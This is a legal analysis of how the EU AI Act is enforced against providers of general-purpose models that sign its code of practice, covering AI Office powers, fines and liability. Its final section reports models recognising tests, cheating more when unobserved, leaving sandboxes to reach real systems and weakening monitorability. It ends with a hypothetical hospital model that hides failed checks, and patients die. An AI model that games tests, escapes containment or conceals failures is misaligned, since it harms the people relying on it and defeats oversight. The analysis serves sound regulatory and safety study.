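According to Mätzler, the first requests were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request, though any answer it gives must be correct. The Digital Omnibus introduced the same distinction between simple and compulsory requests for AI systems, in Article 75a of the Act. But Article 91 makes no such distinction and states that the provider "shall supply the information requested", so a provider would be unwise to treat the title as permission to ignore the request.

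The AI Office may start a "structured dialogue" with a provider before it requests information, access to a model or a corrective measure, but the provider has no right to insist on one. The European Commission writes in its questions and answers on enforcement that it will keep using technical compliance dialogues as it did before August 2026, although it can now follow them up with formal requests.

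An invitation to a structured dialogue also restarts the five-year period within which the Commission can fine a provider, under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure for evaluations and for cases that may end in a fine. It is unclear whether an ordinary technical compliance dialogue counts as a structured one, so a provider might sensibly ask before accepting an invitation.

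### Evaluations by the AI Office

Article 92 gives the AI Office two grounds for evaluating a model, and it must consult the Board before using either. It can assess whether the provider complies with the Act if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The second ground covers only models with systemic risk, but it requires neither an earlier request for information nor any suspicion of an infringement. A signatory can therefore object that it has already answered every question fully only when the evaluation is based on the first ground.

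The implementing regulation gives the Commission far-reaching power to access models for evaluation. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that runs it. It can also ask to inspect and change the system's state during an interaction, and its access can match that of the provider's employees. The access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives.

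The Commission may require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the provider could see the questions used in alignment tests and train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, which would make later results much less informative.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with a provider, and whether they had a contract with one in the previous 12 months or more. The regulation does not automatically disqualify experts who had such a contract, which is probably realistic, since many specialists in testing frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. A provider can object to an expert but must give reasons.

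Article 92 does not limit the evaluators to the methods in the code, so they may find a danger that a signatory missed even though it did everything the safety chapter requires.

### Whether the Commission can order a compliant signatory to act

Article 93(1) allows the Commission to "request" measures from a provider "where necessary and appropriate". The verb is misleadingly mild, because a provider that does not comply risks a fine under Article 101. The Commission can request that a provider:

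- take appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54 (point a);
- implement mitigation measures, if an evaluation under Article 92 "has given rise to serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk" at EU level (point b);
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it (point c).

Point (a) concerns compliance with Articles 53 and 54, so a provider that already meets them has little to fear from it. Surprisingly, it omits Article 55. The Commission can therefore use point (a) to tell a provider without a copyright policy to adopt one, but not to demand better safety evaluations when the existing ones are out of date. For that, it would have to evaluate the model itself and then rely on point (b), or open proceedings for a fine. The drafters may have wanted stronger evidence before the Commission interfered with the design of an advanced model, or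 they may have overlooked the gap, which the Digital Omnibus did not close.

Point (b) does not mention an infringement, so on its plain words the Commission can require stronger safeguards whether or not a signatory broke any rule, provided the finding is serious and well supported. For example, the AI Office's evaluators might get a model to disable the software that monitors it, even though the signatory followed the whole safety chapter. Article 92 supports this reading because it treats investigating a systemic risk as a separate purpose from assessing compliance, and point (b) refers to evaluations under Article 92 without distinguishing between the two purposes.

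Product safety law also allows orders without fault. Article 82 applies this principle to high-risk AI systems. If a national authority finds that such a system complies with the Act but still presents a risk, it must require the company responsible to remove the risk.

A provider could respond that Article 82 supports reading Article 93 to require a breach. In Article 82, the legislature wrote that the authority must act "although" the system complies, and it wrote nothing similar in Article 93. The provider could add that Article 88 gives the Commission powers to "supervise and enforce" Chapter V, and that enforcing a duty presupposes a breach. On this reading, point (b) fills the gap in point (a) by providing the way to enforce Article 55, and "serious and substantiated concern" describes how much evidence of a breach the Commission needs.

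The better view is that the Commission can order a signatory to mitigate a risk even if the signatory fully adheres to the Code, though no court has ruled on the point. The contrary reading is plausible, but it adds a condition that the text does not contain. "Supervise" is also broader than "enforce", and a concern about risk would be an odd way to describe a suspected infringement.

The two readings would often lead to the same result. An evaluation that raises serious concern would usually give the signatory reasonable grounds to doubt its Model Report, and the code would then require it to update the report and reconsider whether the risk is acceptable. A signatory that ignored the evaluation would no longer be following the code. The results would differ when the signatory reconsiders in good faith and still finds the risk acceptable, but the AI Office disagrees.

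In that case, adhering to the code would help the signatory argue that a further measure is not "necessary and appropriate". The Commission has assessed the code as adequate and would have to explain why this model needs more. An order under point (b) also would not be a finding that the signatory had infringed the Act.

### Restriction, withdrawal and recall

Point (c) sets no condition of its own. Read literally, it would let the Commission recall any general-purpose model whenever it considered this necessary, without evaluating the model first. A provider would object that the Commission could then avoid the evaluation in point (b) by choosing a harsher measure. That objection is convincing, at least where the recall is based on a systemic risk. The EU principle of proportionality also requires the Commission to choose the least restrictive measure that works, so it could hardly recall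 a model over an incomplete documentation form.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September 2026 that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The Act defines recall and withdrawal only for AI systems, so it is unclear what recalling a model would involve. If a company runs its model on its own servers, it can cut off access within minutes, although every product built on the model would stop working. If it has published the weights for download, it can stop distributing them but cannot retrieve copies already downloaded.

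The implementing regulation adds a faster procedure that lets the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases before it opens proceedings. These measures may include keeping a model off the market. The Commission must show a risk of serious damage and make a "prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning that the available evidence points to a breach on first examination. Adherence to the code is therefore more useful here than under point (b), since a signatory that actually complies with the Act should not face an interim order, however worrying its model is.

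The legal basis for interim measures is open to challenge. Articles 88 to 94 do not mention them, whereas the EU's Digital Services Act includes the equivalent power over online platforms in the main law. Implementing acts may not supplement the law they implement, and Ebers criticised the draft code on the same principle. The Commission could answer that point (c) already allows it to restrict a model, and that the regulation only limits how it does so in urgent cases. The first provider to receive an interim order would probably test this in court.

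### Binding commitments

Under Article 93(3), only providers of models with systemic risk can avoid an order by offering mitigation measures during a structured dialogue. The Commission may, but does not have to, accept the offer by making the commitments binding by decision and declaring that there are no further grounds for action.

This is one way a measure in the code can become a legal duty. For example, the AI Office might worry that a model could weaken its own monitoring, and the signatory might offer to release the next version in stages, a mitigation the code suggests. Under the code, the signatory could have chosen another suitable mitigation or withdrawn its signature. After the Commission's decision, it would have to carry out the staged release even if it left the code.

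After the decision, the Commission can still reopen the closed proceedings under the implementing regulation if the provider breaks its commitments, if the measures prove ineffective, if the provider supplied misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. The last ground could apply often, since users regularly discover new capabilities in a model after its release.

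It is less certain that the Commission can fine a provider simply for breaking a binding commitment. Article 75c expressly allows this for AI systems. For models, Article 101 refers to measures "requested" under Article 93, whereas the provider itself offers a commitment. The Commission could instead reopen the case, request the same measure under Article 93(1)(b) if an evaluation supports it, and fine the provider for refusing.

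### The provider's procedural rights

Article 94 gives providers the rights in Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation (2019/1020). The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the provider how to challenge it. It must also give the provider at least ten working days to comment before it adopts the measure, unless the matter is too urgent to wait. A signatory that receives a draft order would use this period to show what it has done under the code and why it thinks that is enough.

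Providers have further safeguards in proceedings that may lead to a fine. The Commission must send its preliminary findings and give the provider at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The provider can then see the documents that the findings mention, with confidential passages redacted. Outside lawyers and technical experts whom the provider names can normally read the whole file without redactions, except for internal documents and correspondence between authorities. Signatories and non-signatories have these same rights.

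### The first requests for information

The Commission began using these powers within a month, sending its first formal requests on 24 August. Its officials had already been talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent hacking incidents before the powers took effect (Reuters, Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

The Commission confirmed the requests at its midday briefing on 1 September, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), on the Spanish trade blog TIC's en la Web. The requests covered the safety of the most advanced models, as well as copyright and transparency. *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*, from the trade publication GRIP, reports more than 30 recipients. The Commission did not name them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*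 (2026).

Signing the code does not seem to have determined which questions a provider received. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions on Article 55, which applies to those models whether or not the provider signed. Signatories may have benefited indirectly, because the AI Office had been holding technical dialogues since 2025 and most of the relevant providers had signed. Nobody outside the Commission can check this without a list of recipients.

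By 9 October, the Commission had also sent OpenAI and Anthropic its requests about their hacking incidents, the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026). According to a report summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

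*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market, and the incidents happened during testing. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase refers to planned trials of AI systems and does not fit an accidental escape well. The Commission has a stronger argument under Article 55(1)(b), which expressly requires providers to assess risks that stem from developing a model. The provider could reply that this duty begins only once the model is on the market.

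Signing the code cannot settle this dispute. Signatories accept commitments that cover development, but the code can't extend the Act to activities that the Act exempts. But if a model is now on the EU market and presents systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate it under Article 92 for its current risks, whether or not the earlier testing was exempt.

### Staffing and the dispute over pace

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If the code's drafters were right that 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, that is about two to seven people per company, and some of these companies release several models a year. The Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as Lead Scientific Adviser, and can bring in outside experts. But it needs its own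 staff to decide what the experts should test and what the results mean for a provider's legal duties.

Several politicians think the Commission has been too slow. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's July incident from a company blog post, as 高 reports. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. In an interview summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), Axel Voss, a German member of the Parliament from the Commission president's party, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. He also considered the Commission's working methods unsuited to such a fast-changing field.

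In an open letter to EU leaders in November, three civil society groups, joined by two members of the Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, asked the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. They also argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, so the EU needs the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results. This criticism applies particularly to the code, because a signatory's main evidence is reports it wrote itself.

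In September, Regnier replied that the Act is "fully enforced" and no longer "just a set of rules on paper". He added that the providers should get their advanced models under control. In October, according to Bot Mutiny, technology commissioner Virkkunen said that the Commission was ready to take "all necessary steps" to make companies follow the rules.

By early December, the Commission had not announced any evaluation under Article 92 or any measure under Article 93. The law partly justifies the delay. To evaluate a model for compliance, the Commission must first request information and find the answers insufficient, and it had no detailed rules for evaluations until 10 August. But it could have used the other ground in Article 92, which allows it to investigate a systemic risk without waiting for answers. Because the unit is so small, a staff shortage may explain the delay better than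 the law does.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, published before August, predicted that the first months of enforcement would affect whether providers treat the code as a serious compliance framework or a voluntary gesture. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would not mean that either company had infringed the Act, and if the Commission found no grounds for a fine, it would have to close the proceedings by a formal decision.

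## Fines and damages claims against a signatory

The Commission can fine a provider under Article 101 if it finds that the provider has broken the AI Act. A signatory can use the code to argue that it was not negligent, and the Commission must consider code commitments when it sets the amount of the fine. People harmed by a model can also sue the provider for damages. National courts decide those claims, and the code does not govern them.

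### The four grounds for a fine

As Osborne Clarke reproduce Article 101, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently:

- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act;
- failed to comply with a request for documents or information, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
- failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

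The code matters most for infringements of the Act's own duties, such as an inadequate evaluation under Article 55. It can't excuse a company that ignores a request or denies evaluators access. It also helps little against a fine for refusing a corrective measure. The Commission can probably order some measures without showing fault, but a company that refuses one usually does so deliberately, which is enough to establish intent.

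Misleading information is also a risk for signatories, because they regularly send the AI Office reports that it has not formally requested. Article 91 mentions the fine for misleading information only in connection with formal requests, so a misleading Model Report probably does not by itself expose a signatory to that fine. But the AI Office can formally request the same report, and a provider that then submits it uncorrected risks a fine.

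### How large a fine can be

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit therefore applies to providers with a turnover above €500 million.

| Annual worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €10 million | €300,000 | €15 million |
| €400 million | €12 million | €15 million |
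| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €50 billion | €1.5 billion | €1.5 billion |

For the smallest company in the table, the maximum fine exceeds its annual turnover. Article 99, which covers fines by national authorities, avoids this by applying the lower of the two limits to small companies. Article 101 has no such rule, so a start-up has to rely on the Commission's duty to keep fines proportionate.

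The 7% figure that people sometimes quote also comes from Article 99, but applies to prohibited practices, with a fixed alternative of €35 million. A model provider could face this fine for breaking the ban on intimate images with its own image generator, for example, but not for breaching Article 53 or 55.

The AI Act is less clear about whose turnover counts. Article 99 uses "undertaking", which in EU competition law can mean a whole corporate group, whereas Article 101 refers only to providers. A developer with a much larger parent company could argue that only its own revenue matters. The Commission would probably reply that companies could then reduce the maximum fine by putting their models in a small subsidiary.

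Article 101 also mentions a "periodic penalty payment", which grows until a company complies, but neither Article 101 nor Articles 88 to 94 empower the Commission to impose one. The Commission's implementing regulation repeats the phrase. A provider charged a daily penalty for refusing access to its model would have a good case that the penalty has no legal basis.

If an infringement is continuous, the five-year limit on imposing a fine runs from when the infringement ends. Each investigative step restarts the limit, up to ten years in total plus any time the case spends in court. A signatory may therefore have to defend an evaluation long after retiring the model, which is a good reason to keep its records.

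### Whether a signatory was negligent

The EU's courts have set a low threshold for negligence. In the *Schenker* case (2013), freight companies in Austria had fixed prices after their lawyers advised that this was lawful and an Austrian court classed their agreement as a minor cartel. The Court of Justice held that neither the advice nor the ruling protected them from a fine. A company is at fault if it cannot have been unaware that its conduct was anti-competitive, even if it believed the conduct was legal. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the Court applied much the same test to fines under data protection law, and it would probably apply it to fines under Article 101 of the AI Act.

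This test treats mistakes about the law more harshly than mistakes about facts. A signatory that thinks a week of testing satisfies Article 55 has made a mistake about the law, and its good faith will not help much. If a signatory tested thoroughly with the best available methods but the model concealed a capability, it made a mistake about a fact that a careful company would also have made. The records that the code requires help because they show what the provider knew before release and why it chose its methods.

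Even on questions of law, a signatory is in a better position than the freight companies, because the Commission, which would impose the fine, has assessed the code as adequate. If a signatory reports a cybersecurity breach within the code's five days, the Commission could hardly call it negligent for not reporting on the third day, unless the delay was obviously dangerous. The argument is weaker where the code only requires state-of-the-art work and lets the provider decide what that means.

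Signing can also make it harder for a company to claim that it didn't know about a risk. The safety chapter warns that models may deliberately underperform on tests, so a signatory can't claim that it was unaware of this possibility. A competitor that refused to sign could have read the same warning, but the signatory committed to act on it.

### How code commitments affect the amount

When imposing a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. It must also take into account commitments made in codes of practice, although the sentence requiring this omits the word "take" ("shall also into account").

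Article 101 refers to commitments "made", so a literal reading could give a company credit for signing the code and then doing nothing. It is much more sensible to credit what the signatory carried out, particularly on the subject of the infringement. For example, a good copyright policy is little evidence of whether a company was careless in testing for cyberattacks.

Article 101 of the AI Act requires the Commission to consider code commitments when it sets a fine, but does not specify a discount. This duty is an advantage because in competition cases the Commission gives no discount for internal compliance programmes, and the courts have accepted this. The advantage may still be modest. When the Commission fined Deutsche Telekom for its prices in 2003, it reduced the fine by 10%, from €14 million to €12.6 million, because the German regulator had controlled those prices. The Court of Justice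 upheld the reduced fine in 2010.

The wording also leaves open whether a broken commitment can increase a fine. Data protection law offers some precedent, because authorities must consider adherence to codes of conduct when setting fines. In guidelines from 2017, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that breaking such a code could show negligence or intent. However, if signatories paid more than other companies for the same infringement, lawyers would advise their clients not to sign.

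When setting a fine, the Commission can consider why a signatory broke its commitment. If a signatory and a non-signatory each release a model without testing it for cyberattack risks, their infringements are equally serious. But if the signatory had planned the test under the code and cancelled it to meet a launch date, its own documents may prove that it acted deliberately. The Commission could then justify a higher fine based on that intent, without adding anything for the broken promise. It should not increase the fine for breaking a commitment that goes beyond the Act, because the fine punishes an infringement of the Act.

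With the first formal proceedings reportedly still in preparation, the Commission has not yet shown how it will weigh code commitments.

### The hearing and the court's review

Article 101 gives the provider a right to be heard before any fine. Under the implementing regulation, the provider exercises this right by responding in writing to the preliminary findings. The regulation does not mention an oral hearing, which companies can request in competition cases. The Commission may ignore a late response, but it can extend the deadline if the provider gives good reasons before it passes.

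The provider can then challenge the fine in the EU's courts. Article 101 gives the Court of Justice "unlimited jurisdiction" over the amount, so the judges can replace the Commission's figure with their own. If they think the Commission gave too little credit for code commitments, they can reduce the fine. They can also increase it, as the EU's General Court did in 2007 when it slightly raised BASF's fine for taking part in a cartel.

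### Whether official assurances protect a signatory

A signatory might argue that the Commission encouraged it to rely on the code and can't punish it for doing so. EU law protects such reliance through the principle of legitimate expectations, but only if an authorised source gave precise, unconditional, consistent and lawful assurances. In *Schenker*, the argument failed because the Austrian court had no power to declare that conduct complied with EU competition law. Signatories don't have that problem, since the Commission both assessed the code and enforces the Act, but they would have difficulty finding an assurance that is precise enough.

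The Commission's adequacy opinion is probably too general to be a promise of immunity, because it concerns the text of the code and not any company's work under it. Under the code's terms, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, which also makes it hard to read the opinion as such a promise. The promise to focus enforcement on adherence does not indicate what the AI Office will conclude.

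The good-faith assurances for the code's first year are more specific. They could defeat a fine for delays in that year, though the Commission would point out that its later, more cautious wording made them inconsistent.

A signatory would have its best argument if the AI Office had approved its particular plan in writing. Even then, the approval would cover only the facts the company had disclosed, and the Commission might dispute the official's authority to give it. The AI Office's silence would give the signatory a much weaker argument. In 1987, the Court of Justice held that the Commission's 26-month delay had given a Dutch company reason to think its state aid was safe from recovery. But the Commission had to decide whether that aid was lawful, whereas the AI Office has no duty to approve a Model Report.

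### Claims by injured people

Fines do not compensate people harmed by an AI product, who have to sue for damages instead. The most important EU law for these claims is the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which makes manufacturers liable even if they were not at fault. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this date from 9 December.

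Older products remain under the previous directive, from 1985, which left it unclear whether software was a product. An update can bring an older model under the new rules if it is a substantial modification. Generally, this means the update changes what the product does in a way the manufacturer's original risk assessment did not foresee, and either makes the product more dangerous or creates a new hazard.

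The new directive expressly covers software, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. Under a recital, providers of AI systems count as manufacturers, so a company that sells a chatbot is clearly covered. The directive does not mention general-purpose models, but a model built into another company's product should count as a component. If a defect in the model makes the product defective, the injured person can claim from either company. The model provider can escape liability by proving that the other company's design or instructions caused the defect.

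The directive covers software because software can cause damage when it runs, and so can a model. A provider therefore could not convincingly argue that a model's weights are only a file of numbers and so fall under the directive's exclusion for mere information, such as the text of an e-book.

Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive. They can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of data they do not use professionally. They cannot claim for purely financial loss or discrimination alone. The organisations whose systems OpenAI's and Anthropic's models entered in 2026 would therefore have no claim under the directive, even if it had already applied.

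A manufacturer is also not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. This defence could apply to harm from a model that is still in testing.

### How a claimant proves a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers how safe the product is, and the manufacturer's diligence is not a defence. According to one recital, a company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A signatory therefore can't defeat a claim just by showing that it followed the code's safety chapter. It also can't use the defence for defects caused by complying with legal requirements, because the code is voluntary.

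If a home assistant built on a signatory's model disables a boiler's safety cut-off to save energy and a resident is injured, the resident must prove the defect, the injury and the causal link between them. This would be hard without access to the model. The directive eases the burden of proof through several presumptions, which the provider can rebut.

The court must presume a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. A breach of Article 55 of the AI Act might trigger this presumption, but breaking a commitment in the code does not. The resident would argue that the Act is product safety law and that systemic risks include harm to public health and safety. The provider would answer that Article 55 regulates what companies do rather than the properties of their products, and that it concerns risks on a much larger scale than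 one boiler.

The provider would probably win this argument over a late incident report, because reporting late doesn't make the model less safe. Its argument would be weaker if it had left out a necessary safeguard, since that omission affects the product itself. The courts have not yet decided whether Article 55 can trigger the presumption.

The court must also presume a defect if the provider withholds relevant evidence after the resident has presented a plausible claim. The court can order disclosure of what is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. A signatory is likely to have a Model Report, evaluation results and a record of why it accepted the risk. These documents may show that the signatory anticipated the problem, but they may also help it rebut a presumption, for example by showing that the model behaved safely with the same boiler until another company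 changed the software.

If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the resident only has to show that a defect is likely. The directive's recitals give AI as an example, and claimants do not have to explain how the system works. This matters a great deal for models whose behaviour even their developers can't fully explain.

### The defence that nobody could have discovered the defect

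Under the development risk defence, the manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the manufacturer knew. In 1997, the Court of Justice held that an industry's normal practice does not set the standard for the same defence in the old directive.

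The standard for this defence resembles the code's state-of-the-art standard in that both go beyond common practice. However, the defence depends on whether any accessible method could have revealed the defect, while the code's standard concerns whether the provider used sufficiently advanced methods. If a university had published a test that would have exposed the assistant's behaviour, the provider would lose the defence even if experts reasonably preferred other tests. Even a careless provider could succeed if the best test would have missed the defect.

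Courts have also distinguished between an unknown danger and a known danger that nobody can detect in a particular product. In 2001, the English High Court applied the old directive to patients who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. The blood authorities knew that some donations carried the virus, but for part of the period they had no way to tell which ones. The judge rejected the defence because the danger itself was known. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had taken a similar approach in a 1995 case about a reused mineral water bottle that exploded because of a tiny crack.

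These cases are a problem for AI companies because the code lists deception and misalignment as possible causes of harm. A claimant could argue that a provider knew its model might misbehave and sold it anyway. The provider could reply that a general concern about a technology is much less definite than a virus known to be present in some bags of blood. A model's hidden misalignment might count as either a general concern or a known risk.

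Under the directive, the defence depends on what was known when the product went on the market "or" while it was under the manufacturer's control. A provider free to choose would pick the release, when people knew least. But a recital mentions only the period of control, and a provider that can still update its model remains in control of it. If researchers found a way to detect the defect in March, after the release, and the assistant injured someone in June, a court would have good reason to reject the defence.

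### Differences between countries

The directive leaves member states little freedom, but they may keep existing laws that exclude the development risk defence. They may also introduce new exclusions for specific types of products if the public interest justifies this. A country could therefore deny the defence to AI products, after notifying the Commission and waiting up to six months for its opinion.

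The table combines the accounts in Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) and Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026). All the laws in it except Hungary's were still drafts when the two firms described them.

| Country | Development risk defence | Proof in technically complex cases |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | Not available | Draft requires difficulties, but not "excessive" ones |
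| Sweden | Available | Draft requires difficulties, but not "excessive" ones |
| Germany | Available, except for genetically engineered products | Closely follows the directive |
| Hungary | Available, with limits for medicines | Broadly follows the directive |

Under Finland's approach, the resident with the boiler could win even if no scientist in the world could have found the defect. But Finland and Sweden may have made proof easier than the directive allows. Reed Smith points out that the directive does not expressly allow countries to change this threshold, so the courts may have to decide whether they can.

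Many countries were also late in putting the directive into national law. By August 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not submitted a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. A directive can't by itself impose duties on a private company, so an injured person in a country that missed the deadline would have to rely on the old national law, which the courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

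### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022. The directive would have made evidence easier to obtain and causation easier to prove in fault-based claims, including claims by companies. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

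Businesses harmed by a model therefore depend on contracts and on each country's general law of negligence. The code is more useful to a signatory in negligence cases than under the product liability rules, because a court deciding whether a company took reasonable care will consider which precautions the industry recognised at the time. Following the code would be good evidence of reasonable care, and departing from it without explanation would be evidence of a lack of care. A national court can still require more than the code does.

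The incidents of 2026 revived the debate. In October, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for new liability rules, which the Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, who led the Parliament's work on the Digital Omnibus, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that technology commissioner Virkkunen has also maintained that the Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents. But the critics are right that there is a gap, because the Act's fines do not compensate a company whose systems an agent has damaged.

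### Copyright claims

The copyright chapter gives no immunity from copyright claims either. It states that it does not affect compliance with copyright law, and Kennedys note that signatories remain responsible for ensuring their policies comply with each member state's copyright rules. The chapter also requires signatories to handle complaints from rightsholders, but *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) explains that this leaves the remedies and sanctions in EU and national law unaffected. A novelist, for example, can complain to the provider and still sue for damages or ask a court for an injunction.

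Signatories can sometimes use their adherence as evidence. EU law allows companies to copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the rightsholder has reserved them, and crawler records can show that a signatory respected robots.txt. But a court may find that the rightsholder validly reserved the works in another form, or that the model's output infringes copyright despite the safeguards the code requires. In November 2025, a few months after OpenAI signed the code, a Munich court held at first instance that the company had infringed the copyright in nine German songs because its models had memorised the lyrics and could reproduce them.

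## Whether a signatory is protected when nobody can verify alignment

A signatory's protection is least certain when its model passes every test and then causes harm that no test predicted. This could happen to any provider of a frontier model, because nobody can yet confirm that such a model is aligned. Much of the evidence for this limitation comes from the providers.

### What the best current tests can show

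Anthropic, a signatory, argues in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. One of its main claims is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects all their behaviour. If such a model did exist, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm, so much of the argument depends on there being no such model. Anthropic also concedes that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

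METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training worked. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

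The reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

One reason for doubt is that a model may realise it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The testers therefore hardly ever saw how the model behaves when it suspects nothing. The finding does not show that the model hid anything, since it could suspect a test and still behave as usual.

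Anthropic tried to measure whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects what it does. An investigator used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, to review transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher meant that evidence from the tools linked awareness of the test to a concrete choice by the model. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes Anthropic's finding that 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

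A small outside experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can make it behave better. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same statement made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

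Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. This is a large improvement, but the numbers alone are not enough to determine how much of it comes from the model getting better at recognising tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed with the low rating, but described judgements of this kind as ultimately "a function of vibes".

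In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" because of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, so the cases are not clear proof of misalignment. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases. A later search of about 481 million found no others as severe.

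UK AISI deliberately allowed internet access in a separate test of Mythos 5. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Providers can partly make up for weak tests by monitoring a model in use, typically with a second AI model that reviews the first one's actions and written reasoning. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

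### A release that follows the code

Suppose a signatory releases a model in March 2027. The signatory has run every state-of-the-art evaluation, with outside evaluators taking part, and has explained in its Model Report why it considers the risk of loss of control acceptable. Hospitals in six member states use the model to run their computer systems, including the software that checks prescriptions. The model reported every failure during testing, but in the hospitals, where nothing suggests a test, it starts to conceal failed checks so that it appears to meet its performance targets. Patients receive the wrong doses, and several die.

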